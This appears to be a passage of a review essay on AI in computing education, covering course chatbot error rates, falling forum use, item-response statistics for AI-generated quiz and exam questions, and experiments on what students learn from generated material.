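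| Virginia Tech (Doney) | Students | 959 reviews of generated answers | Average correctness of 1.40 on a scale from −3 to 3, with no error rate |

The Michigan instructors called an answer correct if it was right for the student's message alone. To count as helpful, it also had to move the project forward and be advice that staff might reasonably give. All 30 answers to debugging questions were correct, but only 12 of the 15 that explained test cases were. Those 15 are too few to prove much, but a plausible reason for the difference is that the chatbot could not retrieve code files, so it had to explain tests without seeing the code behind them.

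The error rate at Mines was much lower, but two of the three courses were less advanced than Michigan's, and the questions there were not all about one hard project. Nearly half of the errors were calculation mistakes. In one, the assistant gave about 1.47 × 10⁻³⁸ where the right answer was about 7.96 × 10⁻³⁹. In another, it misapplied the formula for a computer's average memory access time. When the data is not in the fast cache, the correct formula adds the time to check the cache to the time to fetch the data from main memory. A student who is still learning the formula would have trouble spotting a mistake in it.

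Even a low error rate adds up when nobody checks the answers. Students at Mines asked more than 20,000 questions that semester, so an error rate of 2.17% would mean more than 434 wrong answers. The paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed, and all its authors are current or former employees of the company behind the assistant. The figure may still be right, but an outside check would be useful.

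Students' reviews at Virginia Tech can't be used to calculate Disdoc's error rate, partly because students were not always rating correctness. In one exchange, a student asked when and where the final exam would take place. Disdoc replied that it did not have this information, which was true because the course had not yet published it. A reviewer gave the reply the top score for relevance, the lowest for helpfulness and 0 for correctness. Students also earned extra credit for up to five reviews, so some may have rushed through them. In a survey at the end, 63% of respondents said Disdoc was occasionally wrong, but only about 20 people completed it.

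Some of Disdoc's problems came from its documents. Someone had left the previous semester's syllabus in the collection, and the search returned passages from it 88 times, making it the eighth most retrieved document. Disdoc could therefore have given students outdated deadlines. Two students also reported answers that used the wrong programming language or missed basic facts about a project. Doney suggests this was likely because the project was in C but its tests were in Python, so a question about a failed test could fill the prompt with Python code.

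Disdoc listed its sources under each question, with a preview and a link, so that students could check an answer. They clicked on about 2.5% of the links. Doney notes that the previews may have been enough, but also that students may have simply trusted the generated answer.

### Which answers escape judgement

Students chose the exchanges in the Michigan sample. Each project group had to submit three to get credit, and most groups had used the chatbot more often than that. They may have picked exchanges that went well, or just the first three they found. The random sample at Mines avoids this problem, but it covers only students who decided to use the assistant. Those who got a bad answer early may have stopped using it, in which case their later questions would be missing from the data.

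User reports also miss errors in answers that nobody rates. The University of California, Berkeley, asked students to rate each hint from its homework assistant, 61A Bot. Students rated only 27% of the hints, and nobody judged the rest (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Qi and colleagues, 2024, *61A Bot Report*). Of the rated hints, students found 70% helpful and 20% insensible, misleading or wrong. The 20% may be too high if annoyed students were more likely to respond, or too low if students failed to notice that a hint was wrong.

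An expert who reads the exchange later can catch errors that the student missed, but sees only what the student typed. Suppose a student asks how to make a program wait for a thread to finish, but the fault is that the thread never starts. A correct explanation of waiting would pass Michigan's test and leave the program broken. A teaching assistant might have asked to see more of the code. The Michigan chatbot could not hold such a conversation because it treated every message as a new question.

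The researchers at Michigan, Mines and Virginia Tech did not judge staff answers by the standard they used for the assistants' answers, so an error rate of 8% could be better or worse than the staff's.

### Why forums have become quieter

61A Bot does not post on a forum. When a student's code fails a test, the testing software offers a hint from GPT-4, which receives the homework question, the code and the error message. Berkeley introduced it for the whole class in spring 2024. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues give these figures for forum questions in the introductory part of the course:

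| Questions per 1,000 students | Autumn 2022 | Spring 2023 | Autumn 2023 | Spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,119 | 1,741 | 1,296 | 1,185 |
| About homework | 141 | 344 | 126 | 88 |

Homework questions fell by about three-quarters between spring 2023 and spring 2024, and total questions fell by about a third. The researchers compare spring with spring because different kinds of students take the course in autumn. But spring 2023 was unusually busy, which makes the drop look large. The overall question rate in spring 2024 was still slightly higher than in autumn 2022, when there was no bot.

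Students could also use ChatGPT. The course banned it, but staff could not enforce the ban and did not measure how many students used it. The table helps somewhat in separating ChatGPT's effect from that of 61A Bot. Students could use the bot for homework but not for labs or projects, so it had no direct effect on questions about anything other than homework. Those questions fell by 21%, from 1,397 to 1,097 per thousand students. Something other than the bot must have caused most of that fall, and ChatGPT is an obvious candidate. Homework questions fell by much more, which suggests that the bot also had a substantial effect.

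The autumn figures support the same conclusion. The introductory part of the course in autumn 2022 ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A year later, with ChatGPT widely available and 61A Bot on trial with 400 students, homework questions were down by only 11% and the overall rate was up. Growing use of ChatGPT still complicates the comparison. It can explain a faulty loop but can't tell students when an exam is, so as more students took it up during 2023 and 2024, homework questions would have fallen faster than other questions even without a course bot.

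Most requests to the bot did not replace a forum question. At the spring 2023 rate, the 872 students in spring 2024 would have asked about 300 homework questions on the forum. They asked 77, about 220 fewer, while the students who shared their data made 27,419 requests to the bot. Students seem to have used it mainly for help they would never have requested in public. At Michigan, too, more than half of the groups said they never or rarely used the chatbot in place of the forum or office hours.

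Forum posting has also fallen in courses that had no bot. *When GenAI Arrived, Forum Participation Fell* (Zahn, Hridi and colleagues, 2026) covers eight semesters of two courses at North Carolina State University. In a first programming course for engineers, average posts per student fell from 3.98 before autumn 2023 to 1.78 afterwards, a drop of 55.3%. Every later semester had a lower average than every earlier one. The course banned generative AI until autumn 2024, when it gave students an internal tool, so a course bot can't explain the first year of the decline. Public chatbots probably contributed, though the researchers say their data cannot establish a cause.

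Their other course, the second in the sequence for computer science students, provides much weaker evidence. Posts per student fell 16.9%, from 26.65 to 22.14. But the last two semesters averaged only 4.90 and 6.89, so the two before them must have averaged about 40, well above the earlier level. The sharp drop came in autumn 2024, when the course moved from Piazza to Ed, which has fewer types of post. That move could account for the whole decline. The high average before the drop is also uncertain, because the spring 2024 data covers 26 students, fewer than one in ten of the class.

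Public chatbots can also affect other kinds of help. *A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (2024) describes how a teacher stopped hiring tutors in 2023 and had students practise asking ChatGPT instead. Visits to office hours fell from around six a week to about three a quarter. This is one teacher's experience, but one might have expected more visits without the tutors.

Students will probably keep using the forum longest for questions about their particular course, because a public chatbot lacks the information to answer them. When Ai and colleagues gave ChatGPT some of the Michigan students' questions, it did well on general concepts and debugging but badly on the project's requirements. Pasting in about half of the specification did not help with the one question they tried it on. A current chatbot with the full document would probably do much better, so students may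 stop bringing these questions to the forum too.

61A Bot's designers worried that teachers would see less of students' struggles, and this may affect weaker students most. In the second North Carolina State course, Zahn and colleagues found that students with low final grades posted significantly less than those with high grades after autumn 2023, but not before. The change of software and the small samples make this finding uncertain too. A course's own bot can at least keep a record of what students ask, which teachers don't have when students use ChatGPT. The assistant at Mines has a page where teachers can look through past conversations.

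## Statistics from real quizzes and exams

Students' answers show how a quiz question works in practice, while an expert reading the question can only guess. Researchers seldom collect this evidence. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 60 papers on generating test questions with language models, most of which did not analyse students' answers to see how the questions worked.

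### What the answers reveal

For each question, quiz software usually reports the share of students who answered correctly and a discrimination index. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Generative AI for Automated Quiz Creation* (Kusam, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines this index as the share of top students who answered correctly minus the share of low performers who did. If 90% of the top group and 50% of the bottom group know what `list(range(1, 4))` displays, the index is 0.4. If everyone knows, it is 0, and the question doesn't help the teacher see who understands more. A negative index often means that the answer key is wrong, because the strongest students lose the mark for giving the correct answer.

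Both statistics depend on who takes the test. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) describes an introductory computing exam in autumn 2021 that had separate domestic and international papers. Most of the problems were the same, but the average pass rate was 69.0% on one paper and 37.7% on the other.

Item response theory deals with this by estimating the students' ability and the questions' properties together. Its two-parameter model gives the chance that a student answers a question correctly:

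P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the student's ability, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a student has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply the chance rises around that point.

For a question with *a* = 1.3 and *b* = −0.45 and an average student (θ = 0), −*a*(θ − *b*) is −1.3 × 0.45 = −0.585. Since exp(−0.585) is about 0.557, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / 1.557, or about 64%. The table compares this question with one that has the same difficulty but much lower discrimination.

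| Student's ability (θ) | *a* = 1.3 | *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 33% | 46% |
| 0 | 64% | 53% |
| 1 | 87% | 61% |

A teacher could learn something about a student from the first question but very little from the second. According to *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a paper about an educational dataset, discrimination is often low because guessing, ambiguous wording or irrelevant complexity hides the skill the question should measure.

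The model assumes that a very weak student's chance of answering correctly falls towards zero, although anyone guessing among four options has a 25% chance of being right. It also needs many answers per question to estimate *a* and *b* well, and most university classes are small.

### Swapping an instructor's questions at random

For *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), Witsken, Crk and Gultepe randomly replaced some of an instructor's questions with ones written with ChatGPT. The 25 students were taking an eight-week online course on operating systems at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville. The instructor had written 32 multiple-choice questions for four quizzes and two exams, and the researchers asked GPT-4o for a counterpart to each.

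The instructor checked every generated question in two passes. In the first, the instructor read the question to check that its directions were clear, that it contained no accidental clues, and that it matched the original question's purpose. In the second, the instructor worked out the answer and checked that the correct option was there, that the wrong ones were plausible, and that the question took about as much effort as the original. If a question failed, the researchers started a new conversation with the same prompt, and they never edited the output. Most of the generated questions failed. The researchers obtained acceptable counterparts for 24 of the 32 original questions. They failed to get one for five others despite many attempts, and ran out of time for the remaining three.

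One rejected question shows why the second pass mattered. It asked how many disk operations it takes to fetch the inode of `/dir1/dir2/file.txt`. (An inode is a file system's record of a file's details.) It didn't specify whether the root directory's inode was already in memory. The count is six if it was and seven if it wasn't, but the options were 2, 3, 4 and 5. A later version stated that the root inode was in memory and included 6 among the options.

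Software then gave each student either the instructor's question or its counterpart, choosing at random each time. Students averaged 0.83 on the instructor's questions and 0.74 on ChatGPT's. The difference was statistically significant, but two problems weaken this result. First, the 0.83 includes the eight questions without a counterpart, which account for about 40% of the answers to the instructor's questions. If students averaged about 96% on those eight, there would be no gap on the matched questions, but that would be a very high score, so some real difference seems more likely. Second, the significance test treated all the answers as independent, although the 255 answers to ChatGPT's questions came from only 24 questions, so a few bad questions could have produced much of the gap.

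Students could rate how likely it was that a human alone had written each question. Their average rating was about 62% for the instructor's questions and 60% for ChatGPT's, which is not a significant difference. Witsken and colleagues identified a group of students who seemed good at telling them apart, with an average error of 0.35, where 0 is perfect and 1 is always wrong. However, a student who was certain that a human had written every question would have had an average error of about 0.36, because only 255 of the 714 answers were to ChatGPT's questions. The group may simply have tended to answer "human". The two passes had removed the questions with obvious faults, so students might find unchecked output easier to recognise.

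The researchers also compared embeddings of the questions and the course textbook. The generated questions were closer to the book, with an average cosine similarity of 0.21 against 0.14 for the instructor's. The textbook dates from 2014 and is easy to find online, so it was probably in the model's training data. Witsken and colleagues suggest that this resemblance may not have helped students because they may not have read the book and were used to the instructor's way of teaching and asking questions. The study did not test either explanation.

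### Harder questions and worse questions

A lower average score may mean that a question requires more understanding, or that vague wording confuses students who know the material. Suppose 40% of a class answers each of two questions correctly. On the first, 80% of the strongest third and 10% of the weakest third succeed, so the question is hard but useful. On the second, 40% of each group succeed, so knowing the subject doesn't help, and the teacher should suspect the wording. Witsken and colleagues do not report this difference between strong and weak students, called discrimination, and eleven answers per question would be too few to estimate it, so the cause of the drop from 0.83 to 0.74 remains unknown.

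Kusam and colleagues compared quizzes written by ChatGPT and by an instructor, with 47 students in a graduate course on artificial intelligence at the University of Michigan-Dearborn. One group took the instructor's quiz while the other took a ChatGPT quiz on the same topics, and the groups switched for a second quiz later in the term. ChatGPT's quizzes were easier overall and were worse at distinguishing strong students from weak ones. But a few of its questions, including some on false negatives, were poorly written and gave so little context that most students chose a wrong answer.

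One of the printed examples also appears to have the wrong key. The question is about the time complexity of breadth-first search, which explores a tree level by level. The answer is usually written O(*b*^*d*), where *b* is the number of branches at each node and *d* is the depth, but the option marked as correct is O(*d*^*b*). Students who had learned the formula would lose the mark, and a negative discrimination index can reveal this kind of mistake.

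ChatGPT's questions were harder than the instructor's in Illinois and easier in Michigan. Differences in how the questions were checked may explain this. Witsken and colleagues rejected any question that seemed to take less effort than the original, which would have removed many easy ones, whereas Kusam and colleagues deliberately avoided having a person select the questions. The Michigan comparison also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the person using it, because the instructor wrote one set of quizzes and a teaching assistant prompted ChatGPT for the other.

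### Exams for 71 classes

Isley and colleagues ran a much larger study at American colleges in spring 2025. They used o3-mini, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model, to write a ten-question exam for each course from its syllabus, homework and past exams. The process worked as follows:

1. The model writes one question, aiming for a difficulty at which an average student would score about 50% on the exam.
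2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as a judge and keeps or rejects the question.
3. Up to five accepted and five rejected questions go back into the writing prompt as examples, and the cycle repeats until the judge has accepted twenty.
4. A final round of judging removes unsuitable questions and any where the judge disagrees with the key. The ten hardest of the rest, in the judge's estimation, become the exam.

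These exams went to 1,208 students in 71 classes. Another 478 students, in 20 statistics classes, answered questions from a 2012 practice exam for Advanced Placement (AP) Statistics, a standardised American high-school course. Neither the students nor their instructors knew where the questions came from. Some of the 71 classes were in computer science, but Isley and colleagues do not state how many, and their averages combine all subjects.

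| | Generated questions | AP questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 60% | 39% |
| Mean difficulty (*b*) | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Mean discrimination (*a*) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Reliability at its highest point | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated ability that comes from real differences between students rather than measurement error. It is calculated from the information each question gives at a particular ability, *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *a* is the question's discrimination and *P* is the chance of a correct answer. This is largest when *P* is one half, so a question with a discrimination of 1.3 gives at most 1.69 × 0.25, or about 0.42. The exam's information, *I*, is the sum for its ten questions, and its reliability is *I* / (1 + *I*). Information peaked at an average of 3.85 for the generated exams, which gives a reliability of 3.85 / 4.85,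 or about 0.79.

The generated questions were clearly easier than the AP questions. Their slight advantage in discrimination could be due to chance, since the 95% credible interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.25. After this filtering, o3-mini's questions seem to have separated students about as well as professionally written ones.

The comparison has several weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They did not assign the exams at random, and they compared AP questions in statistics with generated questions in many other subjects. The generated exams were tailored to each course, while the AP questions came from a fixed list of 24, from which o3-mini chose the best match. Instructors could set the exams as homework, so students may have looked up answers. The analysis also assumes that each student's ability stayed the same throughout the semester. If the classes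 with generated exams learned more than the statistics classes, the generated questions would look easier than they were.

The generated questions also had far fewer answers each. A typical one had perhaps 17, the average class size, while each AP question had around 200. When data is scarce, the statistical model pulls its estimates towards the overall average, so a poor generated question could easily look average. This could explain why the generated questions looked so uniform. None fell into the lowest band of discrimination, while two of the 24 AP questions did.

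The extended version of the paper prints a whole exam for a programming languages course, which has faults that these statistics would not reveal. One question asks for a benefit of separating a language's syntax rules from its semantic rules, and the only sensible option is that each can change "without impacting each other". Another asks what may go wrong if someone changes the grammar without updating the semantic rules, and the only sensible option contradicts the first answer by saying that the language may behave inconsistently. Three other questions are about designing a language that combines several programming styles, although the prompt asked for a different concept each time.

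*Rasch-Based Comparison of Items Created With and Without Generative AI* analysed a university entrance exam taken by 2,263 people in Baja California, Mexico. ChatGPT's questions tended to be harder than those created without generative AI, and the two sets separated stronger from weaker test-takers about equally well.

### Questions that nearly everyone gets right

GPT-4o mini wrote a final test for a natural language processing course in a data science programme. An analysis of 17 questions gave a discrimination of 0.75 and a difficulty of −4.31. These values imply that an average student would have about a 96% chance of answering a question correctly, and a student two standard deviations below average would have about an 85% chance.

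A difficulty of −4.31 is an extrapolation, because only about one person in 120,000 would have an ability that low. In practice it means that almost nobody got the questions wrong. Seventeen such questions would have a reliability of about 0.26 for an average student, compared with about 0.77 for the ten-question exams in the field study. The test could confirm that the class had learned the basics, but it was a poor way to rank students. Nobody gave a human-written test for comparison, so the result does not show that using GPT-4o mini caused the low difficulty. The course's usual tests may have been just as easy, or the students may have been unusually well prepared.

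Newer models have produced easy questions too. An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, used two small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, to write questions for two data science courses at Drexel University. Students took a short quiz on the material every 15 to 20 minutes during lectures. They gave 7,888 answers to 311 questions, about 25 per question. On roughly 70% of the questions, every student was right. This matters less than it would in an exam, because the quizzes were meant to help students remember what they had just heard. But questions that every student gets right have no discrimination, so the instructor could not use them to see who was falling behind.

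The models had labelled a third of their questions easy, a third medium and a third hard. These labels had almost no relation to the share of students who answered wrongly, with a rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models also gave each question a level in Bloom's taxonomy, and these levels had a correlation of only 0.02 with the share of wrong answers, though the two sets of labels agreed closely with each other (0.90). Questions labelled hard had longer stems and options and were more likely to contain numbers, so the models seem to have labelled questions by how demanding they looked. Students did slightly better on questions with longer options, perhaps because the extra detail hinted at the answer.

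With so many questions that everyone got right, no set of labels could have reached a correlation of 1. But the correlation would have been almost 0.8 if the three labels were equally common and nearly every question that someone missed had been labelled hard. A bigger problem is that many of the remaining questions may have been missed by only one or two students in 25, and one student's mistake is weak evidence that a question is hard. An and Wang therefore show that a teacher shouldn't rely on these labels, but their data is not well suited to testing whether models can judge difficulty in general.

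Models have done better at rating the difficulty of programming exam problems. In *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids*, the ratings put individual problems in roughly the right order, more successfully in a data structures and algorithms course than in an introductory one. Programming problems may vary more in difficulty than quiz questions about a lecture that has just ended, which would make them easier to rank. The ratings failed to predict results for whole exams in the introductory course, because differences between groups of students affected those results more than differences between problems did.

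### Distractors based on students' own misunderstandings

A question that nearly everyone gets right often has distractors that nobody chooses. Shimmei, Uto and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Who Your Students Are*, tried to fix this with AnaQuest, a method of prompting GPT-4o with what a particular class has misunderstood. They tested it in a human-computer interaction course in autumn 2024.

For eight weeks, students answered two open-ended questions a week, giving 50 to 56 answers on each of 16 topics. AnaQuest put the answers into a prompt with the learning objective and five examples. GPT-4o then wrote three correct and three incorrect statements about each topic, basing the incorrect ones on mistakes in the students' answers. For comparison, the researchers used a plain prompt to ask ChatGPT for the same kind of statements, without the students' answers. The instructor chose three statements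 for each generated question and wrote eight more questions by hand.

On the final exam, students had to identify which of the three statements were correct. They could choose any of the eight possible combinations, or "I do not know". They earned one point for a right answer and lost a seventh of a point for a wrong one, so random guessing would earn nothing on average.

Fifty-seven students took one of two versions of the exam. The average discrimination was 0.89 for AnaQuest's questions, 0.85 for the instructor's and 1.07 for plain ChatGPT's. Shimmei and colleagues count AnaQuest's figure as a success because it is closest to the instructor's, but higher discrimination is normally better, so plain ChatGPT did best on this measure. The difference may well not be real, because the researchers dropped nine of the 28 questions for extreme estimated difficulty, leaving only six or seven from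 each source. The rule removed four of plain ChatGPT's ten questions and three of AnaQuest's, and it would have removed a question like those in the language-processing test. The averages therefore leave out the easiest and hardest questions, although extreme difficulty is one of the main things a teacher would want to know about.

The analysis of the incorrect statements gives AnaQuest stronger support. Shimmei and colleagues modelled how likely students of different abilities were to believe each one. Plain ChatGPT's statements were more obviously false, and mainly students of very low ability believed them. AnaQuest's were closer to the instructor's in difficulty and discrimination. This is consistent with the students' answers having supplied believable mistakes, though the sample is again small.

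Three instructors who regularly taught the subject also rated the questions without knowing their sources. They gave similar ratings to all three sources for clarity, correctness, complexity, fit with the learning objective and willingness to use the question. They rated the instructor's questions slightly lower than the generated ones for correctness, possibly because some of the wording was ambiguous. The students' answers showed the difference in how tempting the incorrect statements were, but the instructors' ratings did not.

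## Experiments on what students learn from generated material

A clear and accurate explanation can still teach a student very little. If a text traces a `while` loop line by line, an expert might rate it highly and a student might follow every sentence, yet the student might still be unable to say what a slightly different loop prints, because the student did none of the tracing. Quiz questions help partly because recalling the answer takes effort, so a well-written question that takes no effort may do little good. The benefit also depends on the student, which a rater who sees only the text can't take into account. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (Noviello, Sibia and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the "expertise reversal" effect, in which support that helps beginners hinders students who no longer need it.

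To measure learning, researchers have to give different students different material and then test them all. The meaning of the result depends on what the comparison group received.

| Generated material compared with | Question the comparison can answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Is the material worth adding? |
| Human-made material of the same kind | Can a model's draft replace a teacher's? |
| Another format, such as text instead of video | Which format teaches better? |
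| Other generated material | Which way of prompting works better? |

A teacher who is thinking of letting a model write next year's exercises needs the comparison with human-made material, which computing researchers have neglected.

The timing of the test also matters. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and allowed some of them to use AI chatbots. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

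### Trace videos against text

In 2025, Noviello and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment in two CS1 courses, at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) and the University of Toronto Mississauga. They randomly gave students either a narrated video or a text explaining how a short program runs. The video highlights each line of code as it runs, next to an animated analogy. For a `while` loop, the animation shows a search through boxes for a bunny. The text contains the code, a general description and a step-by-step account of how the code runs. After each topic, students wrote a program, which made up 80% of their score, and answered two multiple-choice questions.

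An AI system wrote the scripts and produced the animations. The first author then lightly edited the videos to fix timing and layout and make them clearer.

| | TU Delft | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Java | Python |
| Students | 151 | 961 |
| Participation | Voluntary, with a prize draw | Required |
| Topics | 5 | 3 |
| Immediate score, video minus text | +5.4 points | +0.2 points |
| Later exam questions | No significant difference | No significant difference |

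The scores appear to be out of 100. The gain at Delft was statistically significant and came mainly from `while` loops, where the video group scored 8.2 points higher. Many students dropped out of the voluntary exercises. The analysis covers 138 students for `while` loops but only 20 for file writing, so the Delft result provides little evidence about the later topics.

The published p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 9 points at Delft and −1 to 1.3 points in Toronto. The gains therefore probably differed between the two courses, and Toronto's result is not just a failure to detect a gain as large as Delft's. Noviello and colleagues suggest that Java's extra syntax gives beginners more to keep track of, so a video helps them more. They also suggest that some Toronto students, who had to take part, may have paid little attention to either version. The experiment can't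 separate these explanations.

The exam results are hard to interpret. Each topic had only one matching question, and the figures listed as exam differences seem to be F statistics, because they reproduce the p-values beside them. F statistics measure the strength of the evidence, not how many marks separated the groups, so a small lasting benefit remains possible.

Noviello and colleagues also sorted Toronto students into three groups by how engaged they said they had been. Students with low or high engagement did better straight after the videos, while those in the middle did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the videos direct the attention of less engaged students, while those in the middle already get what they need from the text and find the extra pictures redundant. This explanation doesn't cover why the most engaged students also did better.

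A more basic problem with these groups is that students reported their engagement at the end of the course, after they had seen the material. The videos seem to have raised one kind of engagement, drawing inferences and connecting ideas, so they may have moved some students from one group to another. In that case, the groups were no longer comparable. The engagement survey also covers only 398 of the 961 students. Noviello and colleagues rightly call the analysis exploratory.

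They don't say who wrote the text explanations, or whether a model helped. If a model helped, the experiment compared two kinds of generated material. If not, any difference could come from the author or the format. The text, as they describe it, also lacked the analogy. The experiment is useful evidence on whether a course should make such videos, but it can't show whether a model explains code as well as a teacher.

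### Explanations from several angles

*Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* reports an experiment with 971 first-year engineering students who were learning C. Each student saw three GPT-4o explanations of a short program, generated either by running the same general prompt three times or by using separate prompts about the function, the concept behind it and the program's goal. Students then answered a multiple-choice question and an open one, such as how a recursive sum compares with one that uses a loop.

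Almost all students got the multiple-choice questions right with either version. On the open question about the first program, 47.9% of students with the varied explanations were correct, compared with 40.2% of those with the general ones, and the gaps for the two other programs were about as large. The effect was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.095), but it may still be real because the gap was similar for all three programs. The two versions were also more alike than the design suggests, because the printed explanation of the function nearly repeats one of the general ones.

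All the students received explanations written by a model, so the experiment tests a way of prompting. It does not show how much students learned from either version.

### Practice questions and study guides against nothing

The data science study by An and colleagues compared students' quiz scores with and without generated practice questions. In week 6 of two courses at Drexel University, students answered five multiple-choice questions after every 10 to 15 minutes of lecture, with immediate feedback and unlimited attempts. In week 8 they had no practice questions. They took a quiz on each week's material a week later, and averaged 89% for the week with practice and 73% for the week without.

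An and colleagues did not randomly assign students to practise. Both courses had practice first, and the two quizzes covered different topics. If the material in week 8 was harder, or students were more tired near the end of term, scores would have fallen anyway. They also don't report how closely the quiz questions resembled the practice ones. The comparison uses 31 scores from the first quiz and 27 from the second, mostly from the same students.

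Some benefit is still likely. Psychologists have studied retrieval practice since the early twentieth century and have repeatedly found that recalling what they have learned helps students remember it. But practice usually beats no practice, whoever writes the questions, so the study provides little evidence about the model. Because no students practised with a teacher's questions, the 16-point difference does not show that generated questions are as good as a teacher's.

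The students also saw only the best of the output, because the researchers had rejected about two-thirds of the generated questions. At that rate, someone would have to read about 120 to 180 questions to get 40 to 60 usable ones for a two-hour lecture with eight to twelve breaks. An and colleagues did not measure how long the checking took.

One faulty question asked for the result of `arr[-3:, :-1]`, where `arr` is a table with the rows `[1, 2, 3]`, `[4, 5, 6]` and `[7, 8, 9]`. The code keeps all three rows and drops the last column, which gives `[[1, 2], [4, 5], [7, 8]]`. The options were:

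- `[[7, 8], [4, 5]]`
- `[[1, 2], [7, 8]]`
- `[[4, 5], [7, 8]]`
- `[[7, 8], [4, 5], [1, 2]]`

None of the answer options is correct. In an exam, students would lose a mark on this question. In practice with immediate feedback, it could do more harm, because the software would present one of the wrong answers as correct, and a student who trusted it might learn a false rule about negative indices.

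The Drexel follow-up by An and Wang had no comparison group for learning.

An economics study, *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026), used a somewhat better design. It examined a first-year course at a British university in which one exam covered both microeconomics and macroeconomics. In 2024/25, students received generated podcasts, lists of common questions and study guides for the macroeconomics half only. A graduate teaching assistant first checked everything against the course documents, and revised the prompts or regenerated sections where necessary. The previous year's students received none of these materials. Macroeconomics marks were 2.34 higher, out of 50, than one would expect from the microeconomics marks and the previous year's results.

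About three-quarters of that gain came from the lowest-scoring fifth of marks. Dang and Nguyen argue that weaker students benefit most when a tutor checks the material, because they are the least able to spot a model's mistakes themselves. But nobody received unchecked material, and Dang and Nguyen accept that extra material of any kind might have helped the same students. The new macroeconomics resources may also have led students to revise that subject more and microeconomics less, which would produce the same pattern without any overall gain in learning.

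### Generated against teacher-written material

There appears to be no published trial that randomly assigned computing students to generated or teacher-written versions of the same material and then measured what they learned.

The closest experiment is a trial of an AI lecturer, although no student in it learned from a generated lecture. In *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) recruited 140 undergraduates in Beijing to study two modules of a general course on artificial intelligence. They randomly assigned them to a live lecture by a computer science teacher, recorded lectures with a separate chatbot, or an AI lecturer that students could interrupt with questions. Students with the AI lecturer felt more in control of their learning and finished sooner. The system can write its own lecture scripts, but the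 researchers had it use the human teacher's slides and script, in an imitation of the teacher's voice. This kept the content the same for everyone, which suited a study of delivery.

Experiments on teaching videos in general come closer to the missing comparison. Dang and Nguyen cite two from 2025, by Netland and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, in which students learned about as much from AI-generated videos as from human-made or recorded ones. The researchers controlled the videos' content in both experiments, so the results are encouraging for checked material but not for a model's unchecked first attempt.

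A direct trial in computing seems feasible. Witsken and colleagues randomly swapped an instructor's quiz and exam questions for generated ones, and a course could do the same with practice exercises and then give everyone the same exam. The main obstacle is enrolling enough students. Each group would need about 175 students for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, and nearly 1,600 for a difference of 0.1, which is more than almost any single course has.

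### Two wider trials

Two large trials have tested AI in teaching more broadly, with apparently opposite results. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, describes a trial at a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, covered it in July 2026 under the headline *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026). The researchers randomly gave some teachers an assistant based on GPT-4o and adapted to the national curriculum, while the other teachers carried on as usual. The trial lasted ten weeks in spring 2025 and covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students.

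Teachers mostly used the assistant to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students found the courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 46th percentile of the comparison group. Achievement did not change on average and fell only among students whose teachers had been getting weaker results before the trial. Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, puts that fall at 0.129 standard deviations and notes that many students scored near the top of the exams, which makes differences among strong students hard to see.

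The second trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), found learning gains. It involved 42 instructors, whose classes enrolled 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Each instructor proposed a use of AI for their own class, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. They measured learning by comparing each class's supervised exam results with those from earlier years. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) when they analysed individual students and by 0.26 (0.02 to 0.51) when they analysed whole classes. The larger figure would move an average student to about the 63rd percentile, but both estimates are imprecise.

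Most of these instructors built tools that students talked to, such as tutors that withheld the final answer, guides to the syllabus and simulated clients, rather than using AI only to write handouts. Some tools generated practice problems or whole practice exams on request. The average class combined three kinds of use, and the trial was too small to show which ones helped, so the gain can't be credited to generated exercises.

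Neither trial offers much evidence about computing courses. The university classes were in applied subjects such as statistics, optimisation and machine learning. One tool helped students debug Python in a lab, but introductory programming is not among the subjects listed. The abstract of the Turkish paper lists no subjects, and Barshay and Kirschner mention no computing classes.

The results may differ mainly because of what the AI replaced. In Turkey, generated notes and assignments probably took the place of ones that teachers would have written or chosen themselves. At the universities, most of the tools, such as the practice questions at Drexel and the economics study guides, gave students practice and feedback that they would not otherwise have had, so they could help without being better than a teacher's own work.

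The instructors' effort may also matter. Those in the university trial had volunteered, attended training and described their plans in writing before they knew which group they were in. One wrote a prompt two or three pages long, and another abandoned a chatbot that kept giving away answers. In Turkey, the median conversation with the assistant contained two prompts. Kirschner takes this as a sign that teachers accepted what the model gave them, but it is only limited evidence, because a teacher could request a worksheet once and then spend an hour editing it elsewhere.

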